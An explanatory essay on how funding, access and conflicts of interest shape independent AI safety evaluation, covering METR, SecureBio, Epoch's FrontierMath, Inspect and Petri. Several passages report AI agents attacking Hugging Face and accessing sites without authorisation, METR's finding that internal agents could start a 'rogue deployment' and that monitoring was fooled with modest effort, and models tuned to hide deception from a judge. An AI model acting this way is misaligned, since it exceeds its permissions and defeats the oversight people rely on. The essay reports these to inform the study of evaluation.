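# How funding and access shape independent AI safety evaluation

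## What independent evaluators produce and what they depend on

Independent AI safety evaluation is the testing and review of AI systems by independent evaluators, which are organisations that the systems' developers neither own nor govern. The developer whose model or safety practices they examine is the assessed company. Some evaluators measure what a model can do in fields such as hacking or biology, some look for bad behaviour such as lying, and others review a company's safety procedures. Evaluators include nonprofits, government institutes, university groups and consulting firms. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that has pushed for laws on the subject, puts the field at a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

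Who funds these organisations and who gives them access became pressing questions in 2026. That summer, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) built with OpenAI's models attacked the model repository Hugging Face. Vanguard's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) lists US federal agency websites and an Australian government health portal among the other sites the agents wrongly accessed. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to take in embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with some of an employee's access. At the end of that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on outside evaluation.

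### Four products

A benchmark is an evaluation tool made up of a fixed set of test tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. AfroBench, from the African research community Masakhane, tests language models in 64 African languages, and other researchers can rerun it on new models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) points out that AfroBench's makers adapted many of the tasks from English datasets, so a low score may result from the adaptation rather than the model.

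Incident databases record harm that AI systems have already done. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes typical use of a public one, the AI Incident Database. It proposes four categories of risk for auditors to cover and checks them against the 300 most recent entries. The categories covered every incident except those that didn't involve a general-purpose frontier system, such as accidents with Waymo's self-driving cars, and those that didn't cause very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book on machine learning. The second exception depends on a judgement about what counts as significant, but the entries are public, so readers can check them and disagree.

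Guidance documents give evaluators and companies advice on how to do the work, and standards set conditions for it that an outsider can check. In July, NAAIMES (2026), a network of ten members including Kenya, Japan and the European Union, issued a best-practice document for third-party evaluators. AEF-1, an early standard for evaluations of frontier models, requires that evaluators have adequate access, computing power and time, and the freedom to decide the scope, methods and presentation of results. It includes a list of questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest, which the evaluator answers in public.

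An assessment covers one system at one date. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for capabilities useful in biological attacks, received OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before the public release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that an early variant with its external filters switched off rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading screening, whereas earlier models in the same condition had refused more. After SecureBio reported the behaviour, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault would have mattered only if the filters failed or someone removed them.

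### Why most of this work is hard to sell

Published tools, databases and guidance are public goods in the economist's sense. They are non-rival, because one laboratory can run a benchmark without leaving less of it for others, and non-excludable, because the maker has no practical way to keep out people who have not paid. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) applies the standard conclusion to benchmarks: private organisations build too few, because the builder pays for expert time, validation and infrastructure while researchers, regulators, business customers and the public share the benefit.

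Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluation tool costs $2 million to build and is worth $50,000 to each of 100 users. It is worth $5 million in total, $3 million more than it costs, but no single user will pay $2 million for something worth $50,000 to it. If the users split the cost, each would pay $20,000 and come out $30,000 ahead. But a user that expects the other 99 to pay does better by not contributing, since it then gets the full $50,000 of value for free. If enough users reason this way, nobody builds the tool.

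*The Benchmark Ceiling* models the gap with an appropriability parameter, α, the share of a benchmark's value that its builder can keep. Building the benchmark pays only if α times its total value is at least its cost. With the figures above, α would have to be at least 0.4. A user that builds the benchmark for its own needs and gives it away has an α of 0.01.

The builder can raise α by keeping the tool secret and selling licences. At $40,000 a user, it would collect $4 million and cover its costs. But a small university group to which the tool is worth $5,000 would go without, although serving it would cost almost nothing, and outsiders could no longer check whether the test measures what its owner claims. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the result as a proprietary moat and argues for public investment in shared test equipment. The builder's expenses also recur, because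 an old benchmark stops distinguishing between models as they improve, and someone has to renew it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which takes its public-goods framing from the economics of information security, adds that the integrity of a test suffers once companies compete on the scores.

An assessment is easier to sell because the evaluator can give the report to one client and nobody else. Evaluators can therefore offer fee-based assessments, which are evaluations done under contract for payment. Brundage and colleagues note that these can help a client find faults before they cause costly incidents, support the client in court, and give it an edge in bidding for contracts. But a hospital can read a published report for free before adopting a model, so evaluators can more easily earn money from the part of their work that serves the client than from the part that informs everyone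 else.

### Money, access and recognition

Every evaluator needs money for staff and computing power, and Adan and colleagues show how easily this support can end. All twelve African evaluation projects they studied ran on resources with an end date, such as research grants or credits from cloud providers. None was a standing operation with its own computing power, a permanent team and several years to work in.

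The need for access varies more from product to product. The editors of an incident database can do much of their work from published reports. Someone who runs a benchmark must at least be able to send questions to the model, and an assessment before release is impossible unless the company provides the model. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that even those with more access have mostly worked without seeing a developer's live internal systems, which makes it hard for them to judge the safeguards the company applies to its own use of a model. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that much of the developers' power over evaluation comes from holding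 the data, the logs and the models. This lets developers largely decide what evaluators test, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public. Evaluators also need some information about how employers and public agencies use AI systems, but often nobody collects it.

The third thing evaluators need is recognition, because a finding changes little unless a regulator, a court, an insurer, a customer or the assessed company acts on it. OpenAI replaced the variant that SecureBio had criticised, but no law obliged it to. A 2026 Illinois law will require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028, but it doesn't name an authority to approve the auditors. A California law of the same year lets a state agency designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), its term for evaluators that meet tests of expertise and independence, but does not require any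 developer to use one. Accreditation is a formal check by a separate body that an assessor is competent and impartial. It does not yet exist for AI evaluators, and Kalkar and colleagues find that both the criteria and the institutions for it are missing.

### Financial, operational and editorial independence

Each of these needs gives someone leverage over the evaluator, so "independent" can mean several things. An evaluator is financially independent if its income depends neither on the assessed company nor on what it finds. It is operationally independent if it can choose its methods and run and repeat its tests without the company being able to cut off its time, access or computing power. It is editorially independent if it decides what the published evaluation says. Adan and colleagues use slightly different categories: free judgement and publication, the capability to run tests, and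 continuity over time. They insist that these are "not interchangeable", and events in 2026 support that view.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit and one of the best-known evaluators, is almost financially independent of AI companies but still depends on them to do its work. NPR reports that it takes no payment from the companies or their employees apart from free use of their products. METR has disclosed that this free computing power and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. A publicly run institute can also depend on others to do its work, though for a different reason. In a joint exercise in 2025, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing, but the records that Adan and colleagues examined show no sign that the institute ran the models, and others designed the scoring instruments.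 The records don't show whether Kenya chose this division of labour.

SecureBio had editorial freedom but little operational independence when it assessed an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI agreed to five business days of testing and SecureBio got four, although AEF-1 says that at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio narrowed its scope and published these facts. It has less freedom to publish its work with Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* places SecureBio in the lowest of the company's three tiers, where evaluators need approval before they publish, while METR, in the highest, faces only narrow redactions. An evaluator's editorial independence therefore depends on the particular contract.

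Close access can also come without financial independence. The consulting firm Accenture is to place evaluators inside Anthropic with employee-like access under an assessed-party-pays arrangement, in which the company under evaluation chooses and pays its evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic conceded, when announcing the arrangement, that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting the company's tools to other firms. This is hard to reconcile with AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, which says that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

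People disagree about how far back to trace an evaluator's funding. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that a nonprofit can refuse all company money and remain tied to the industry, because its donors made or hold fortunes in AI and its staff move between companies, charities and evaluators. He applies METR's own test to the field, asking whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the ties would trust the assessment materially less. Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant who spoke to NPR, gives the main reply, that people with the necessary expertise will almost inevitably have crossed paths with the companies. Bak-Coleman documents connections but does not show that any of them altered a finding. But METR's test concerns trust, so the connections count against an evaluator even if every finding is sound.

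### Capture

Capture means steering a finding or a standard towards the interests of those who pay for it, write it or sell services under it. A captured finding may contain no false statement. The evaluator may instead leave out the test most likely to embarrass the client, soften a conclusion or publish after the model is on sale. This can happen without anyone giving an order. Adan and colleagues draw on the scholar Meredith Whittaker's account of "structural capture", in which researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid results that might jeopardise their future access.

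Capture of a standard happens earlier, when someone decides which risks count, how much testing is enough or who qualifies to do it. The assessed companies already take part in such decisions. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, has published a report on how its member firms arrange outside assessments "where appropriate". Their involvement makes capture possible but doesn't prove it, since developers also have knowledge of their systems that is needed to write a good standard.

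Kalkar and colleagues make the stronger charge that recent laws and bills focus on catastrophic risk, which suits developers, and neglect more common harms. Their example is a draft bill from Anthropic under which government would act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Legislators may have their own reasons for putting the worst outcomes first. A sceptic could also ask whether the critics' interests shape their argument, because one of them, Rumman Chowdhury, runs Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company that could win work from the broader remit they propose.

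Capture that slants a finding is easier to detect than capture that shapes a standard, because a second evaluator with the same access can repeat the test and expose the slant. If the standard leaves out a risk, every evaluator who follows it will miss that risk, even if their work is honest and well funded.

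## Who pays for AI safety evaluation in 2026

AI companies run most of the safety evaluations they publish, and a small group of donors, governments and companies pays for much of the rest. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, gives the most direct count. It covers 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and how they tested it, and traces every evaluation to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, developers ran 68% themselves. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so, roughly two per card.

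Different developers use many of the same outside evaluators, and some of these evaluators receive money from a developer whose models they help evaluate. The same small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources funds them. The researchers found that this funding is significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce.

Some concentration would appear by chance, so the real data needs to be compared with a random distribution. Suppose 20 grants are assigned at random among ten funders. The average funder makes two grants, but the most active will usually make between three and five. If the most active funder in the real data had made eight, chance would be a poor explanation, because any funder would make eight or more in fewer than one in 200 random assignments.

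Such a result is unlikely to be due to luck, but it doesn't show that anyone behaved improperly. Funders differ in wealth and interests, so if only a few rich donors care about a field, its funding will look concentrated even if those donors never interfere. Concentrated funding does make a few people's decisions matter a great deal. If two or three of the recurring funders lost interest, several evaluators could run short of money at once.

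The map covers only the links that evaluators and funders disclose, so there may be more ties than it shows. Because it starts from documents that developers write, it omits outside assessments that no developer cites. A simple count of evaluations also treats a day's check the same as a month's investigation. The 68% therefore describes what developers report, and the shares of money or effort could be quite different.

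### Donations

Charitable money supports much of the nonprofit part of the field, and the largest sums grew quickly in 2026. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to its most recent tax filing. Both figures appear in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva.

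The two figures aren't directly comparable, since they cover periods of different length and donors may pay out a commitment over several years. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubles the August figure to get $142 million a year. That assumes METR can raise as much again in the following six months, and nothing suggests it can. METR's earlier plans give a better sense of the change. METR wrote in its *November 2025 progress report* that each of its three main workstreams could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in all. Donors went on to promise nearly five times that total.

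METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. In October 2024 the initiative committed about $38 million to Project Canary, a plan by METR and the research institute RAND to build tests for dangerous capabilities and run them before new models come out. METR's share was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). The initiative's backers include the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation, according to RAND (2024). METR now also lists as funders Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's.

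Staffing remains METR's other main constraint, despite its increased funding. It has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. The people METR wants could often work at AI companies instead, so it has to compete with their salaries. The companies being assessed therefore influence the cost of independent evaluation even when they don't fund it.

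Other nonprofits rely on fewer donors. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and runs the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, received $8.5 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in April 2025 and another $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donor who gave $70,000 or more, so readers can see how much came from a single donor. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, has raised over $30 million from several funders and plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*).

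Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to campaign for safety audits. By its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, enough for 14 staff. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, its funders include Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and the AI Underwriting Company. Ralston also gives to METR, a small example of the overlap that the ICML researchers found. The AI Underwriting Company is an insurance business, and Brundage expects insurers to be among the first to demand audits, so the company may gain commercially if AVERI succeeds.

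### Governments, investors and AI companies

Some public bodies test models themselves and also pay outside evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute partners with METR and funds it. METR also advises the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems, under a contract that METR says provides a small part of its income.

A government can in principle provide an institution that continues after a project ends, which a grant can't. Adan and colleagues call the reliance on short-term projects a "structural mismatch" because monitoring AI systems takes years. A larger grant doesn't solve this if it still has an end date. But a public mandate isn't sufficient either. Kenya's AI Safety Institute has a permanent team and several years to work in, yet there is no public record of it having its own computing power. The first wave of government institutes concentrated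 lasting capacity in a few high-income countries.

Public support can also end when policy changes. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* gives the example of the United States, which required AI developers to report to the government only until 2025.

Investors have begun to fund evaluators that sell their services. Vals AI, which builds benchmarks for tasks in particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year. Its investors will expect a return, so it has to find customers. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* also describes investors and other funders as using benchmark scores to decide where to put their capital. An investor who owned part of both an AI company and the firm that scores its models would profit from a good result through both investments.

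The sums are larger when an AI company pays. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in their work on embedded evaluation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, though the money may pay for more than evaluators' time.

AI companies also support evaluators without paying them. They give METR free tokens, the units of text by which they meter use of their models, and METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR calls the amount significant but gives no dollar value. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic also gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools in October 2026. METR could perhaps use its new money to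 buy the tokens it needs for models already on sale, but not for unreleased models, because nobody sells access to them.

### What evaluators refuse, accept and disclose

METR has the strictest rule on donations among the nonprofits described here. It refuses money from AI companies and their employees, as well as donations that others make at those employees' direction. When it can't remove a conflict of interest, it promises to disclose the conflict in the report on the company concerned.

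METR seems to have tightened its rule on gifts from employees of AI companies. In an undated fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, it wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. It listed these gifts among its conflicting incentives. METR now rules them out altogether in *Why donate?*

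AVERI, by contrast, accepts donations from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage presents this as a point in its favour, saying that these donors know how the companies work and want more accountability. He may be right about their motives, but some readers could still see the gifts as influence over oversight rather than support for it. That risk is smaller for AVERI than it would be for METR, because AVERI mainly argues for audits.

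Apollo Research tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, as they do in older industries. Apollo relies on conflict-of-interest policies and publishing norms to protect its results. In January 2026 it announced that it would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal commitment to a public purpose, citing growing market demand for its research and evaluations (Apollo Research, 2026). It also plans safety products, beginning with tools that monitor AI agents, and has assigned them to a separate product team. This separation can reduce the pressure on evaluators to please a potential customer, but the company still benefits from both kinds of work.

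FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* offers the clearest argument for charging. FAR.AI bills the companies it works with so that charitable donations don't subsidise private firms, and gives discounts to nonprofits and public bodies. It also publishes its tax filings. Its argument for charging has some force against METR's approach. METR took no payment from OpenAI when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, so donors paid for a service to one of the richest private companies in the world. METR would answer that its donors are paying for public knowledge, and that a fee would give the company something to withhold next time.

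Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, puts more weight on openness. In its appeal on the donation platform Manifund, it argues that open-source tools reduce conflicts of interest because independent evaluators can use them without relying on a developer's own methods. Unlike the other policies, this lets outsiders who doubt a finding examine the tool that produced it, whoever paid for the work. But they can't tell from the code why an evaluator chose one question over another or decided not to publish.

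### The dispute over donors' ties

Critics continued to question METR's independence despite its rules. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026 and named METR as a suitable candidate, critics raised concerns about its donors and staff. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, was among those who cited its ties to Anthropic's investors and employees.

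The charge about staff is partly true. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR's team includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Barnes worked at the last two. But a former job is weaker evidence of a conflict of interest than a current financial interest, such as shares the employee still owns. The same article links several of METR's main funders to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put large sums into research on the risks of AI.

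The claims about investors are harder to check. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, own or have given away a stake in Anthropic. In a post that drew nearly five million views, the writer Kevin Bass claimed that wealth from this stake helps fund their foundation, Good Ventures, and Coefficient Giving, and that both support METR. Protos reported the claim without verifying it.

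There is good evidence that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Protos cites Forbes reporting of the move, and Forbes later estimated the stake at up to 0.8% of the company. A 0.8% stake would be worth more than $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Moskovitz has said that the shares are entirely in the couple's foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing groups its private investments together and doesn't name Anthropic, so outsiders can't use it to confirm where the shares are.

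The last step, from these charities to METR, is the weakest. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving appears on METR's public list of supporters. But the list ends with "many others" and includes funds that pass on gifts from unnamed donors, so it neither confirms nor rules out the link that Bass claims. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, has said that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. The two bodies are legally separate, which fits his statement, but Good Ventures is Coefficient Giving's founding partner, so the shares could still affect how much Coefficient Giving can spend.

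Moskovitz's reply also answers only part of the objection. If a foundation owns the shares, he can't spend the profit on himself. But the foundation can give away more when Anthropic's value rises, and organisations that depend on its grants would share in that gain. METR's published rule on donations covers AI companies and their employees, but doesn't mention outside shareholders or foundations whose wealth depends on an AI company.

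Bak-Coleman applies his argument about donors and staff to the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum and finds the same people in several of them. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was earlier a founding adviser at Transluce. Page Hedley, who heads another member, Guidelight, previously worked at OpenAI and at Longview Philanthropy. Longview's funds give to METR, according to METR's own list of supporters. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would react if oil companies and evaluators of the oil industry had similar ties.

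His facts about these careers come from the organisations' own websites, but his larger diagram should be read more cautiously. He says it isn't exhaustive, that he made it with extensive help from AI, and that he would welcome corrections. His claim that billionaires' charities set up the evaluators also fits some members better than others, and he exempts a few, including the Center for Democracy & Technology. METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and its donors extend well beyond effective altruism. Some of them still have ties to AI companies. For example, Schmidt Sciences was founded by Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and METR assesses Google's models.

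The forum's definition of independence doesn't address this problem. Besides its condition on other commercial business, the open letter that The Straits Times quotes excludes evaluators that an AI company owns or governs, and evaluators whose payment depends on their findings. An evaluator could meet all three conditions and still get most of its money from a foundation that owns shares in the company being assessed.

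METR's published work gives a mixed picture of whether donors' ties have made it lenient, although Bass's post describes its reviews of Anthropic as suspiciously positive. *Progress Report March* (2026) summarises METR's assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the company's existing monitoring software with modest effort. METR added that current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher's notes almost immediately if they had covered those notes too. An evaluator trying to protect a donor's shares would be unlikely to publish these findings,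 but the findings can't show what METR would have written with different funders.

Donors' influence might also work in the other direction, since people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe tend to fund evaluators who look for signs of one and would have no reason to object to an alarming report. Their preferences are more likely to affect what evaluators study than what they conclude. METR's stated purpose is to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents, which leaves more ordinary harms, such as unfair decisions about job applicants, mostly to others. But METR doesn't study only catastrophic risk. Its randomised trial with experienced open-source programmers found that they consistently overestimated how much AI tools helped them.

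## Open evaluation tools and hidden test sets

Evaluators with little money can build on free software such as *Inspect*, a framework for writing and running tests of AI models. The UK AI Security Institute develops it with the nonprofit Meridian Labs. Inspect comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations, and its MIT licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code.

### An Inspect run, step by step

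An evaluation in Inspect is a "task" with three parts. A dataset holds the questions and expected answers, a solver gets responses from the model, and a scorer grades them. One example in the documentation tests advice on computer security. One of its questions is how to store passwords for a login system, and the expected answer is a strong hashing algorithm with a salt, such as Argon2 or bcrypt. Anyone can read the questions and expected answers, so a security engineer can object to an answer that seems out of date.

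The solver sends each question to the model. In this example, it first adds an instruction to answer in a few words, as if to a reader who knows the subject. Outsiders can read this instruction in the code, which is useful because its wording can change the score. The user picks a model from one of more than 20 providers and usually needs an API key, a code that lets a program use a company's model at the user's expense. Models such as GPT and Claude are not open in the way Inspect's code is. They run on the company's computers, and users can't tell through Inspect whether the company has altered a model since the last test.

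Some tasks require the model to use tools. In a capture-the-flag task, an exercise borrowed from hacking competitions, the model must find a hidden piece of text on a computer. Inspect lets the model run commands and Python programs inside a sandbox, an environment isolated from the tester's machine. One example allows 30 messages and three attempts at the answer.

An outsider who knows these limits can work out how much they matter. If a model has a 30% chance of finding the flag on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in three attempts about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A tester who allows one attempt could therefore report 30%, while one who allows three reports 66% for the same model. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a general problem in which scores for the same model on the same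 benchmark differ because testers don't record their conditions. The charity gave $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, which has built a common format for results. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, has adopted the format.

The scorer for the hacking task passes any answer that contains the flag. This works for a long random string, but with one-word answers it would also pass a list of guesses that included the right one. Free-text answers are harder to grade, so the password example uses a model to compare each response with the expected answer. By default, that grader is the model under test. Users can see this in the code and choose a different grader, as the institute does in its sample command. A mathematics example looks for the answer on a line that begins with a set word. A model that solves the problem but ignores the format gets no credit, so a low score may partly reflect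 failure to follow instructions.

Inspect writes a log containing the settings and, for every question, the model's response, the expected answer and the score, according to documentation from the UK AI Security Institute. An outsider who has the log can read individual answers and grade them again with a different scorer, using the commands in the institute's *Scoring Workflow*. For example, if a model gives its own answers 80 marks out of 100 and a separate grader gives the same answers 65, the 15-point gap must come from the grading. Finding the gap doesn't require running the tested model again.

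A log can still be misleading, because the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect log* includes a command that excludes questions from a finished log's results, and the rescoring command can overwrite the original file. A sceptical reader therefore needs the original log or the means to repeat the run, but the open licence doesn't require testers to provide either.

The framework has bugs, which the UK AI Security Institute lists publicly as it fixes them. One caused questions to go missing when a program read a log. Another let AI agents issue commands that bypassed the recording of their actions. Private software may have just as many bugs, but outsiders would have little chance of finding them or working out which past results they affected.

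### Who maintains the tools

Petri, another open tool, was developed through the fellowship programme at Anthropic, a company whose models it tests, and launched in October 2025. The person running the test describes a situation in a short instruction. An "auditor" model then acts it out in conversation with the model under test, playing the user and simulating any tools. A "judge" model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests. For the first release, Anthropic applied 111 instructions to 14 models. It has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK institute uses it to test whether models tend to sabotage AI research.

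Evaluators who used Petri on Claude relied on a tool that Claude's developer, Anthropic, controlled. Anthropic could have made the judge more lenient towards its own models' habits, although anyone who read the open code could have seen the change. In May 2026 it handed development to Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said this would help keep Petri independent of any AI company, but didn't say in its announcement who funds Meridian Labs. Meridian Labs also inherits Anthropic's original choices about which behaviours to look for.

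The third version of Petri, released with the handover, can test a model with the instructions and surrounding software it has in real use. This makes the model less likely to detect the test and change its behavior. But companies can keep both the instructions and the software private, so outsiders may be unable to run the most realistic version of the test.

The evaluator Transluce has its own tool, Docent, for analysing how AI agents behave. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week project inside the company, starting in early December 2026. Transluce can use some of its own tools there, which gives it control over part of its method. Transluce and its staff take no payment, but OpenAI, the company being assessed, pays for the computing power the method needs and provides devices and workspace.

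Petri runs on Inspect, according to The Rundown AI's *Petri at a glance*, and Docent can import Inspect's logs, turning each tested question into a separate record. Sharing software saves effort, but a fault in Inspect could affect work done with all three tools, so two evaluators who seem to confirm each other's findings may have made the same mistake.

Someone also has to keep the ready-made tests working. Many began as research code that nobody maintained. In a 2025 appeal for $50,000, Arcadia Impact, which manages the collection for the UK institute, said it had asked the institute to fund the equivalent of three full-time staff and received enough for 1.2. The contract was worth about £53,000 over three months. It expected to have about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer bug reports and review contributions on schedule.

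Staff at the UK and US government institutes had told Arcadia that they didn't trust some of the tests and rechecked them, so different teams were repeating the same work. Other tests had stopped working, or might start behaving differently without anyone noticing, when software they relied on changed. The appeal reached its target with $10,000 from Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, and a final $20,000 from Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Hobbhahn wrote that a large funder should be giving hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. The collection had about 90 tests then and has since more than doubled, so there is more code to maintain.

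### Public questions and known scorers

Publishing a test gives its answers to developers as well as evaluators. Language models learn from collections of web pages that can include benchmark questions even if nobody put them there on purpose, a problem researchers call contamination. A model may then repeat an answer without being able to solve a similar problem.

Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 public questions and has memorised the answers to 20 of the 100, chosen at random. On average it could have solved 12 of those 20 anyway, so memorising them adds eight correct answers and raises its score to 68. It would still score about 60 on new questions of the same difficulty. Researchers at the data company Scale AI made this comparison in 2024 by writing new school-level maths problems to match GSM8K, a popular public set. Several models did noticeably worse on the new problems, but the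 strongest did about as well on both sets. A high score on a public test is therefore not evidence of contamination by itself.

Developers can also tune a model to a known scorer without seeing the questions. If a judge model gives higher scores to long, confident answers, training can make answers longer and more confident without making them more accurate. A model trained against Petri's judge could stop showing the signs of deception the judge detects but be no more honest.

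Hidden test sets keep questions out of public training data, but a developer that knows the style of the questions can still prepare for them. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the evaluator must also send the developer the questions and trust it not to keep them. The test set's owner must guard it and replace questions that leak.

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, consider government institutes a good choice when a test requires secrecy or classified information, but warn that using them is expensive and does little to help other organisations learn to build tests. AI companies have the money and expertise, but also an obvious interest in a favourable result.

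### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark shows what can go wrong when a company pays for a hidden test set used to assess its own models. Epoch released the benchmark in November 2024 with hundreds of original problems written by professional mathematicians, and kept nearly all of them private. At the time, the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%. Epoch revised its paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

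The arrangement became widely known in January 2025, after a user of the forum LessWrong complained that contributing mathematicians hadn't been told about it. Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 core problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The two organisations had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't use them for training. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He conceded that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors sooner.

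None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a company can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for example by using it to choose between versions of a model or to decide which areas of mathematics need more training data. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept to the verbal agreement or what else it did with the problems.

Epoch's main remedy was a held-out set of about 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. If a model did far better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on equally hard held-out ones, contamination would be a likely explanation. The set is too small to reveal a slight advantage. A model that truly solves 25% of such problems would, by chance, score more than six percentage points above or below that rate about a third of the time. OpenAI could also have hired mathematicians to solve the held-out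 problems, but that would have meant deliberately getting around the safeguard.

Epoch also tested o3 after its public release in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have given the model more computing power and had used a different selection of problems, so the lower score didn't prove the earlier figure false. But customers could now see a result for the product they could buy, from an organisation that didn't sell it.

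Epoch AI now commits to disclosing industry sponsorship and data access agreements. Before taking on a partner, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence. It still works with OpenAI on FrontierMath, and lists the company as a 2026 client for an audit of the benchmark's data and a verifier for a collection of unsolved problems. Coefficient Giving gave $70,000 in March 2025 to improve the benchmark. Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, so it has a financial interest in the industry whose progress it measures.

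Secrecy also made mistakes harder to find. Epoch's corrected version of FrontierMath, issued in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Outside mathematicians might have caught some of these earlier if the problems had been public, but developers would also have had the answers.

### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, visitors supply the questions. Two unnamed models answer each question, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns these votes into ratings similar to chess ratings. Because there are no fixed questions, nobody can memorise the test in advance, but developers can still gain an advantage from private access to it.

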